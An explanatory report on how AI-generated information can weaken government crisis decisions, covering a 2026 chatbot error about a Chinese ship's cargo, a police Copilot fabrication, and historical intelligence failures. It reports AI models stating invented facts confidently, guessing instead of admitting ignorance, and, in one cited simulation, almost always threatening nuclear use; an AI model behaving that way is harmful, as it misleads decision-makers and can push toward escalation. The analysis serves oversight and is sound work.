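# How reliance on AI-generated information can weaken government decisions in a crisis

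## How governments find out what is happening in a crisis

An international crisis is a confrontation in which leaders believe that war or some other grave harm may be close and that they have little time to prevent it. They have to judge what has happened, what the other side intends and what would follow from each of their options. They can observe almost none of this directly, so governments rely on a long chain of sensors, agents, analysts and advisers. Since the late 2010s, the United States in particular has used artificial intelligence at several points in this chain.

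Epistemic fragility is the tendency of a decision process to reach badly wrong beliefs after a small error or falsehood enters it. ("Epistemic" means "related to knowledge".) Every government receives false reports, and usually a second source or a sceptical official stops them. A fragile process lacks these checks or has them in the wrong places, so officials pass a false report along and it gains authority each time. When AI is involved, the government's own AI tools can make the error, or a falsehood can enter from outside because an adversary planted it or because it was already in the public sources that officials read. These problems need different remedies, because a government can test and correct its own tools but has no such control over what others publish.

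### From a raw report to the adversary's response

The decision cycle is the repeated sequence of collecting information, analysing it, briefing leaders, deciding, acting and observing the response. It begins when leaders delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service, as described in *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin. Collectors turn events into raw reports, such as a satellite photograph, an intercepted call or an agent's account of a meeting. They are best placed to catch a mistake at this stage because they know whether the agent was in the room or the sensor was faulty. Later readers have only the report's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people or machines have done to it since. If that record is lost, they lose most of their chance of catching the error.

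Analysts go through hundreds of such reports and write an assessment, a judgement of what is going on, ideally saying how confident they are. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, has compared the job to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and slipping in others from a different puzzle (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). Colleagues, reviewers and rival agencies can catch mistakes at this stage because they can still go back to the raw reports, which hardly anyone does later.

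Briefers condense the assessments into a page or a few minutes of talk, and they often cut the qualifications first. The leader and the advisers in the room can still ask how the analysts know. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak that she did not think any president would accept "I don't know, the black box just told me so" as an answer.

The leader then decides what to order, using the briefing and a set of options from the planners. Each option depends on a guess about how the adversary will react. Lawyers, commanders and dissenting advisers can object, but mostly to the reasoning, because they seldom have the time or the means to recheck the facts behind it.

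Early in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 175 people. According to the Pentagon's preliminary finding, reported in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, the building had once belonged to the military base next door, but a fence had separated the two since some point between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target. Targets from the database normally pass through a specialist who matches weapons to targets, a lawyer, a plans staff and an operations staff before a strike, but none of them caught the error. Defense One attributes this to speed, arguing that targeting software let planners move faster than they could check. However, it infers this from the outcome, and an out-of-date database could have had the same result in a war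 without AI.

The adversary then observes the action, goes through its own decision cycle and responds, and the first government receives new raw reports of that response. In principle, these reports should correct a wrong belief, but the response can also make the belief true. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is mobilising may put its own forces on alert. If the rival does the same, satellites will then photograph a real mobilisation.

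Some mistakes come to light only long afterwards. In February the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 finished intelligence products, after a presidential advisory board reviewed hundreds from the past decade. Ratcliffe faulted the 19 for political bias and poor method. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) gives a more troubling account of the period, arguing that American intelligence officers are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. If that is right, the checks at the analysis stage are weakening while the agencies send more AI-generated text through it.

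### Signals, noise and false alarms

A warning system can fail by reporting a threat that does not exist (a false alarm) or by failing to report one that does (a miss). The classic study of a miss is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research organisation RAND. It examines Japan's surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941.

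Washington had plenty of information before the attack on Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, and in the first days of December 1941 they knew that Tokyo had told several of its embassies to destroy their codes. According to Roberta Wohlstetter, the government lacked the date, an exact list of targets, and an accurate sense of how desperate and daring Japan's leaders were. She argued that officials failed to see the signals amid the noise, the explanation for which she is still chiefly remembered in RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019). Signals are evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory material around it.

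Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, much of the evidence pointed to a Japanese attack in Southeast Asia. The army commander in Hawaii read a warning of war as a warning of sabotage and had aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, a radar crew detected the approaching planes, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers due from the mainland. Such signals are easy to pick out in hindsight, but each had several plausible meanings at the time, and people tended to choose the one that fitted what they already expected. Collecting more information might not have helped, because it would also have brought in more noise.

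The political scientist Richard Betts's 1978 article "Analysis, War, and Decision" explains why making a warning system more sensitive, the natural response to a missed threat, helps less than expected. A more sensitive system produces more false alarms, and officials who have sat through many of them stop reacting. Grabo's training text *Warning Intelligence* lists this "cry-wolf syndrome" among the standard hazards of warning work. An essay on the website E-International Relations presents Betts's argument as a set of paradoxes within intelligence that make failure impossible to eliminate, which would explain why it returns after every round of reform.

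In a hypothetical example, a government's warning system covers 1,000 tense weeks, ten of which end in an attack. The system catches eight of the ten attacks and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 990 weeks, or about 50 of them, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. After a painful miss, the government lowers the threshold for an alarm. Over the same number of weeks, the system now catches nine attacks out of ten but gives false alarms in 20 per cent of the weeks without an attack, or 198 weeks, so only one alarm in 23 is real. If officials respond by ignoring half of the alarms, with no way of telling which are real, they will act on four or five of the ten attacks, compared with eight before the change.

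This problem arises because attacks are rare, so it affects both human watch officers and AI systems. Better analysis, by people or machines, can ease it by reducing both false alarms and missed attacks, whereas moving the warning threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

Analysts also have to decide when to warn a leader. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision-analysis paper that revisits Pearl Harbor, treats this as a choice between alerting the leader now and waiting for more information. The decision depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving and whether the signals are independent or correlated. Two reports from the same informant, for example, provide less evidence than two from independent sources.

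### What language models add

Governments use different kinds of AI in this work. Computer-vision models scan imagery for objects such as vehicles or missile launchers. They miss some objects and raise false alarms, and testers can measure the rate of each error by running a model on images whose contents they already know.

A large language model, or LLM, is harder to score. LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The model writes its reply a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment as a likely continuation of the text so far, which does not guarantee that the reply is true. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, and a hallucinated report of a troop movement reads exactly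 like an accurate one. Bajak reported that in 2024 Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thought such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. The models of late 2026 are far more capable but still make mistakes, and people may check a tool less when it is nearly always right.

An LLM can also cause the kind of miss Wohlstetter described. To condense 500 reports into a page, it has to leave out nearly everything, and if it drops the one report that didn't fit, the reader can't tell. Software that reads everything could also help. It might have linked Tokyo's order to destroy codes to its earlier request for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, a connection that overworked human readers missed. But filtering requires some idea of what is relevant, and the idea people held in 1941 was wrong.

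Falsehoods from outside can do damage even if a government uses no AI. Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* describes bots that make a claim look far more widely accepted than it is, and deepfakes (realistic audio, video or imagery made or altered with AI) that show trusted figures giving instructions they never gave. A government is working in a contaminated information environment once its public and official sources contain enough falsehood to mislead or to cast doubt on true reports.

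The two routes can also combine. Chatbots look for answers in online material, and Geipel (2025) points out in *The Post-Truth Information Environment, Artificial Intelligence, and International Security* that Russia and other governments have planted false claims there, often on a large scale. An analyst who asks a chatbot a question may then get an adversary's false claim in the neutral prose of the analyst's own software. Geipel offers scenarios and does not estimate how often this happens, but the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously. Even a chatbot with no record of making its own errors could repeat planted claims.

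### How the idea developed

Wohlstetter and Betts wrote about officials and secret reports. Two publications from 2020 looked more broadly at the information that everybody shares. *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a volume from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, examined how social media and online falsehood might affect the risk of nuclear conflict. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote about epistemic security, which they defined as a society's ability to protect the processes through which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. They worked through invented crises in a series of workshops and found, among other things, that new information technologies make it harder to judge whether any single source is trustworthy.

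Seger later illustrated the danger with the example of a text message warning of a likely nuclear strike on the nearest city. The recipient has read about months of tension between nuclear powers, knows that many of the frightened posts online come from bots, and cannot tell whether the message is genuine. The think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute afterwards applied the same workshop method specifically to crises. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, an article in Tech Policy Press, presents their conclusion that protecting information systems is fast becoming a core part of a country's ability to withstand a crisis.

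This work is mostly about whether citizens believe a warning and act together. Epistemic fragility is a narrower idea about the beliefs a government forms, which can be badly wrong even when the public is well informed. The latest research is closer to this idea. Now that chatbots can write plausible strategic advice, researchers have begun to put them into simulated nuclear crises. In *AI on the battlefield*, Desmarais mentions a King's College London study in which the models almost always threatened nuclear use.

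### Where AI now enters the cycle

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the longest record is in imagery. In 2017 the Pentagon set up a task force whose Project Maven used machine learning to make a first pass over drone video and other data. The system was in operational use by early 2018. One descendant, NGA Maven, belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures and maps. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reports the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as saying that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users by May 2025. The agency has formal criteria for evaluating its models and, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, had accredited two of them when Whitworth spoke in 2025.

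By June 2025 the agency was also circulating intelligence products that no human had touched. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* quotes Whitworth on their label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), which is meant to ensure that commanders, the defence secretary and the president know what they are looking at. The label usefully shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result, but not whether the interpretation is correct. Whitworth added that in targeting and warning a human may still need to double-check.

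By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-built chatbot that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material, Bajak reported. In April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) words the claim in much the same way, but Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human took part. The difference matters because a person would ordinarily catch mistakes before a report leaves the agency. Ellis also described planned AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but will not do the analysts' thinking for them.

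Officials defend the pace of AI adoption. Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the agencies may become obsolete before they know it unless they change.

The Pentagon has made speed an explicit rule. The Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls its defence department, issued its AI strategy on 9 January in a memorandum from the secretary, Pete Hegseth. He orders an "AI-first" force and seven leading projects, including Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". New commercial models are to reach users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth lists testing and evaluation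 among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers", and tells it to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. He does call for benchmarks of model objectivity within 90 days, but he treats some of the people who might catch an error before a tool goes into service mainly as a source of delay. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the wider push as a change in who holds decision-making authority as well as a purchase of software.

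GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, is the most visible result and the easiest to misread. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). According to the department's own notice that month, 1.6 million people had used the platform at all (Department of War, 2026), so Michael probably did not mean "every day" literally. By late September the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026).

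These numbers are large, but they mostly reflect office work. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August for unclassified material. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites a person familiar with uses at OpenAI, who said that routine personnel, logistics and contracting tasks dominate. Under the January strategy, the platform would operate at all classification levels, but plans can take a long time to reach users. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product on 9 February, more than six months before service members could open it.

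The Maven Smart System, the other descendant of Project Maven, is closer to crisis decisions. It is an AI decision-support system, which is software that uses AI to summarise information, assess threats or propose options for a human who decides. It generates possible targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage afterwards. News organisations reported in early 2026 that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and then in the war with Iran. Defense One described a more limited role, in which Claude appears to have been an add-on that helped operators use Maven's other parts and did not itself recommend targets. According to officials cited in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a *New York Times* report of August 2026 reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon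 stopped using Claude in Maven after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. They said it had replaced Claude with other companies' models on nearly all the systems that had run it. LLMs therefore remain in classified military systems, but outsiders know little about what they do there.

Vendors' claims need separate scrutiny. The contractor Rhombus Power reportedly used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. That may be true, but one correct forecast is like catching one attack in the example above, and a buyer would also need to know how many invasions the system predicted that never came. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed the decision-support systems that companies were advertising and cautioned that their inner workings are not public. They also cite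 research showing that users have adequately validated few military models of battle other than those based on physics.

The same review collects other governments' statements about what they want from AI. A Russian statement anticipates "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", which no system can do. Japan aims to use AI to speed up its decisions by 2027. A 2020 Australian paper described high-level strategic advice as beyond the AI of the time but worth following closely. Semafor reported that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024.

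Public evidence about China's military use of AI mostly shows intentions. Probasco and colleagues note that China's armed forces have issued calls for software to model the decisions of battalion and company commanders, and that a Chinese firm, StarSee, markets a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". In March 2026 two specialists, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute and Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, told Desmarais that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military in any way. The two accounts are compatible, because a call for software shows only what the military wanted. Outside analysts therefore have almost no public means of telling whether a Chinese assessment in a crisis began with a person or a machine.

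## How AI analysis puts false statements into official reports

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. Officials then rechecked the intelligence behind the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. If their sources are right, the chatbot's mistake got through analysis, briefing and decision, and people caught it only after the operation was under way.

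### The Chinese ship

The episode began when an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and drew its conclusion about the cargo from both, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). Europa Press reported in *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) that the manifest information came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. Nobody has reported that anyone in the reporting chain had seen the cargo.

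The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. This probably did more damage than the original error, because a formatted report from a military command looks as if people have already checked it, while a chatbot's reply still looks like something to check. The analyst did not notice the mistake, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone else reviewed the text before it went out.

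Commanders treated the report as accurate and planned an interception. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* attributes this detail to the same two sources, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes it to the other two. Officials then went back to the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's role and called off the operation, and the ship continued on its way.

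Most accounts credit unnamed officials with this last check. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst, which may be a garbled reference to the analyst who had used the chatbot. If the error was caught in a routine review before any boarding, the system has a working final safeguard, but if one official happened to be curious, the military was lucky. None of the accounts explains what prompted the closer look.

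CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times noted in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) that its destination is also unknown. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, though this may matter less than it seems. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", a remark Ornedo (2026) repeated in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

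Outsiders can't tell what kind of mistake this was without seeing the manifest and the chatbot's answer. News reports call it a hallucination, and the model may have invented the link to nuclear weapons. It may instead have found a real item and assumed the more alarming use, as a tired human analyst could, because some industrial goods, such as certain pumps, valves and high-strength metals, have both civilian and nuclear uses. The model may also have repeated a false claim from one of the public sources.

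The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told Ornedo that the military assesses "hundreds of potential threats" on any given day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports. The official told Europa Press that the department was committed to verifying intelligence rigorously and using new technology responsibly. The official neither confirmed nor denied the story. Beijing had not commented by 19 September, though Shen Yi of Fudan University told a state newspaper that the military advantages of AI become risks when speed comes before verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

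The case therefore rests on four people whom the public cannot identify, and only one of them said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", the most quoted line. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, took the account seriously enough to ask for investigations by inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs. However, their letter also relies on press reports, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that nothing they released independently establishes what happened. The outline of the account is plausible and specific, and the Pentagon has had the chance to deny it. The claim that the report almost started a war is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive expected a serious diplomatic incident if the boarding had gone ahead, and described what did happen as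 a misuse of resources.

People had reason to doubt the report even before anyone knew about the chatbot. Hardly any ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, and, as with warnings of attack, most alarms about something so rare tend to be false even if the tool seldom errs. A claim this unusual needs extra checking, but in practice its urgency gives people a reason to check less.

### Why language models make things up

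*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, attributes hallucination partly to each of the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow patterns that it can learn, such as how to spell a word or form a plural. Others are arbitrary, such as the birthday of someone who is not famous. If an arbitrary fact appears only once in the training text, the model has little basis for telling the true date from other plausible ones. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model's error rate at this stage should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. What a particular ship carried on a particular voyage is also an arbitrary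 fact, and it was probably nowhere in the training text.

A model could still answer "I don't know", and the second stage of training should teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it doesn't, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

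One proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If an error costs *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure when the penalty is one point, and more than 90 per cent sure when it is nine. The right penalty depends on how the answer will be used. An analyst looking for ideas may welcome a guess about a ship's cargo that is 30 per cent likely to be right, but for someone deciding whether to board the ship, that guess is worse than no answer.

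OpenAI's comparison of two of its models shows how misleading it can be to score them only by correct answers. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. By correct answers alone, o4-mini would rank slightly higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

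The analyst's chatbot had source documents, which generally helps because the model can take facts from them instead of recalling them. But the model still has to infer what two incomplete sources mean together, and if the documents don't contain the answer, it may fill the gap with whatever would usually appear there.

### Why the reader can't hear the doubt

Human analysts tend to show it when they are guessing. Colleagues can hear the hesitation, or they know that the analyst has never worked on, say, shipping. But a chatbot's prose is about as polished when the model has made up a fact as when it has copied one.

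Models contain some information about their own reliability. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that, after the first stage of training, the probabilities the model gave to its answers on a multiple-choice test matched how often those answers were right. The later training that made it a helpful assistant weakened the match. Ordinary users never see these probabilities and have to judge the model's answers from the text alone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that participants overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. An intelligence report that AI has expanded from a short answer can likewise seem more reliable than the short answer without being more accurate.

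### How often models get documents wrong

Published error rates vary so much that a single figure for "the hallucination rate" is nearly meaningless. Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, has models summarise articles using only the facts in them, then uses another model to look for statements that the article does not support. On its original set of fairly short articles, the best models of 2025 made such errors in about 1 per cent of summaries. In November 2025 the company switched to longer, more technical documents, which are more like the ones people need help with. On this harder set, several leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made errors in more than 10 per cent of summaries.

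People who know the subject find more problems in AI answers. In a 2025 study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. About 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, and 31 per cent had serious problems with missing, misleading or wrong sources.

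The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that cannot answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, did this 88 per cent of the time, even though it gave more correct answers overall than its rivals. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reduced the rate to about 50 per cent in early 2026. Developers can therefore reduce guessing, but a model that is right more often than its rivals may still guess when it lacks the answer.

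Companies have since replaced most of these models, and The Maritime Executive is right that newer ones make things up less often. But none of the tests resembles the task in the ship case, where the model had to combine a manifest with intercepted signals. Even a very low error rate adds up. If an agency produces 2,000 machine-written summaries a day and 1 per cent of them contain an unsupported statement, its readers receive 20 such statements a day. Most will be trivial, but no one can know in advance which one will concern a nuclear power.

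US officials told CNN that the military had encountered AI hallucinations in other cases besides the ship. They did not say how many, and the military has not published a count.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Doubt tends to get lost as information moves upwards, and this happened long before computers wrote summaries. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, gave an example in his essay "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. A State Department official asked what the phrase meant, and Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled and had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

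Sometimes the qualification is left out altogether. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and then a shorter public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had left out phrases such as "we judge" and some of the agencies' disagreements, so readers saw judgements as facts. The cuts also made the document shorter and easier to read, which are normal aims of editing.

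*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that language models' summaries of scientific texts were nearly five times as likely as human experts' summaries to make claims broader than the evidence, as when "the drug helped the patients in this trial" becomes "the drug helps patients". The study compared almost 5,000 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Telling the models to be accurate made the problem worse. The exact ratio may not apply to intelligence reports, but a summary could similarly change an analyst's "the items listed could have a use in" to "the ship is carrying".

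A report can lose a caveat after several summaries, even if each summary is likely to keep it. Suppose a report is summarised four times on its way to a leader, in the analyst's write-up, a daily digest, a briefing paper and a spoken briefing, and the caveat has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each one. The caveat then has about a 41 per cent chance of reaching the leader (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The alarming claim it was attached to will almost certainly get there, because that claim is why people pass the report on.

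The origin of a claim can be lost in the same way. In the ship case, the chatbot's original answer was in effect the raw report, and the analyst's question was part of the evidence. A reader would want to know whether the analyst had asked "What is on this ship?" or "Is there anything here that Iran could use in a weapon?" The finished report apparently gave no sign that anyone had asked a chatbot a question. A rule requiring analysts to label AI-written text might have prompted someone to ask about it sooner. According to CNN's sources, different organisations use different AI tools, and there is no single standard for verifying their output.

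Agencies may also fail to keep the records they would need to trace such an error. The US National Archives tells them to keep staff's questions to AI tools, and the answers, when staff rely on them to make decisions. But *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies decide for themselves when casual use has become reliance. The president's own use of AI raises the same concern. Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump in October 2026 about press reports that he had spent hours with the chatbot Grok in December 2025 and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. They argued that such exchanges are presidential records, which by law belong to the public. If the reports are accurate, Grok's advice reached the president without going through any analyst,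 and the chat log may be the only record of it.

### A football match that never took place

A British police case is much better documented. Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. In October the city's safety advisory group, in which the council and the emergency services discuss large events, barred Maccabi's supporters on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence included an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, two clubs that had never played each other.

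Members of Parliament asked where the reference to the match had come from. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee that his force did not use AI. He and a colleague attributed the mistake first to a trawl of social media and later to a Google search. In January 2026, about three months after the ban, Guildford wrote to the committee to correct the record, saying that the reference had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Whether or not his earlier answers were careless, he had been unable to identify the source of a statement in his own force's intelligence.

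The policing inspectorate for England and Wales reviewed the affair for the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood. The chief inspector, Sir Andy Cooke, found that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing view. He found that it had exaggerated the threat from the Israeli supporters and paid too little attention to the threat against them. The invented match was one of several inaccuracies. Others concerned violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, where Dutch police disputed West Midlands Police's account. Mahmood said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

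Copilot did not cause the ban, and the advice would still have been unsound without the imaginary match. The tool added a detail that supported the argument officers were already making, so they had little reason to question it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, may also have played a part. Anyone with a fixture list could have found the error in a minute. A claim about a foreign ship's cargo, based partly on secret intercepts, is far harder to check, and fewer people are allowed to check it.

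### The attack that did not happen in 1964

Human analysts made a graver mistake of this kind in August 1964, and it helped take the United States into the Vietnam War. On 2 August, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the USS *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack and fired at radar contacts for hours, but there was no second attack. On 5 August American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in retaliation, and on 7 August Congress passed the resolution that President Lyndon Johnson later used as authority for the war.

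Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, worked out how the agency's reports had come to support the story. The NSA declassified his study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, in 2005. The first error came before the supposed battle, when a listening post warned that North Vietnamese boats had orders for "military operations" that night. The orders were about salvaging boats damaged on 2 August, but the warning reached the destroyers, and their crews went into a dark and stormy night expecting an attack.

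After the shooting, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the *Maddox*, began to have doubts. He cabled from the scene that freak weather and "overeager" sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and that his ship had made no visual sightings. He recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. His warning reached Washington in time.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, looked for confirmation, and intercepts seemed to provide it. The most important was an apparent North Vietnamese report on the battle. Hanyok found that the NSA had probably merged two separate messages into one translation. A field station had translated one passage as saying that the North Vietnamese had sacrificed two "comrades", but in the NSA's version they had lost two "ships", which matched the destroyers' claims. Hanyok could not check either version against the original Vietnamese,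 which was missing from the files.

The NSA's later summaries did more harm. The agency left nearly 90 per cent of the intercepts that would have contradicted the attack out of its reports to the Pentagon and the White House. Hanyok concluded that analysts had deliberately tried to show that there had been an attack, and that the full body of intercepts would have shown there had not. He found no sign that politicians had ordered this, and the motive was more likely to cover up the original error.

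Misreading, merging and selecting the Tonkin intercepts took several people, any of whom could have objected. In the ship case, a single analyst with a chatbot apparently combined the material, interpreted it and wrote it up. AI also speeds up mistakes, according to one of CNN's sources, who said it "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The analysts of 1964 knew what they had left out, so an investigator could in principle have asked them, but when a model omits a report, there may be nobody who knows that it existed.

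Some of the differences favour AI. A model has no career to protect, and one given all of the Tonkin intercepts and asked what the boats were doing might well have described them as salvaging damaged vessels. But an official who asked for evidence of an attack would have got a neat summary of the wrong 10 per cent of the intercepts. Software can also keep every question, source and draft automatically. With such a log, Hanyok would not have had to work around a missing original.

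With or without AI, a final check is useless if its answer comes from the same process that produced the claim. In the 2026 ship case, officials went back to the intelligence and found the error in the underlying material. McNamara also went back to the intelligence in 1964, but the supposedly independent confirmation he found was a product of the original mistake, and it prevailed over the captain's doubts.

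### The school in Minab

The strike on the girls' school in Minab, at the start of the war with Iran, often appears beside the ship incident as a second failure of AI. The evidence for that is much weaker. Both congressional letters cite the strike. The senators refer to press reports of an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data. Raskin and Garcia raise the possibility that the military killed children on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". These are separate allegations, and the public record supports the chatbot version least of all. (Counts of the dead also differ. Defense One gave 175 and TechSpot gives 168, while the House letter gives 123 children.)

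Defense One reported that the Pentagon at first traced the strike to an out-of-date record of the building. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators have since found that an intelligence analyst had written a note identifying the building as a school, but that the people planning the strike missed it and the computer systems involved did not communicate with each other.

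An outdated record and a note stuck in another system are enough to explain the strike, so it does not look like a case of AI hallucination. Without AI, planners could have chosen the same building from the same old entry, and the note would still have been stuck in the other system.

The targeting software may still be partly to blame. According to The Decoder, earlier reports described the war as the first in which the US military used AI for target selection on a large scale. Defense One argues that planners moved faster than they could check. That may well be right, but nobody has published the evidence needed to show it: who or what nominated the school, how many targets the same reviewers handled that day, and how long they spent on this one. Speed was not the main problem if the reviewers had an hour with the file and still missed the note. But if they had only a few minutes because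 the software had queued up hundreds of other targets, the AI was partly to blame, even though everything it showed them was in the database.

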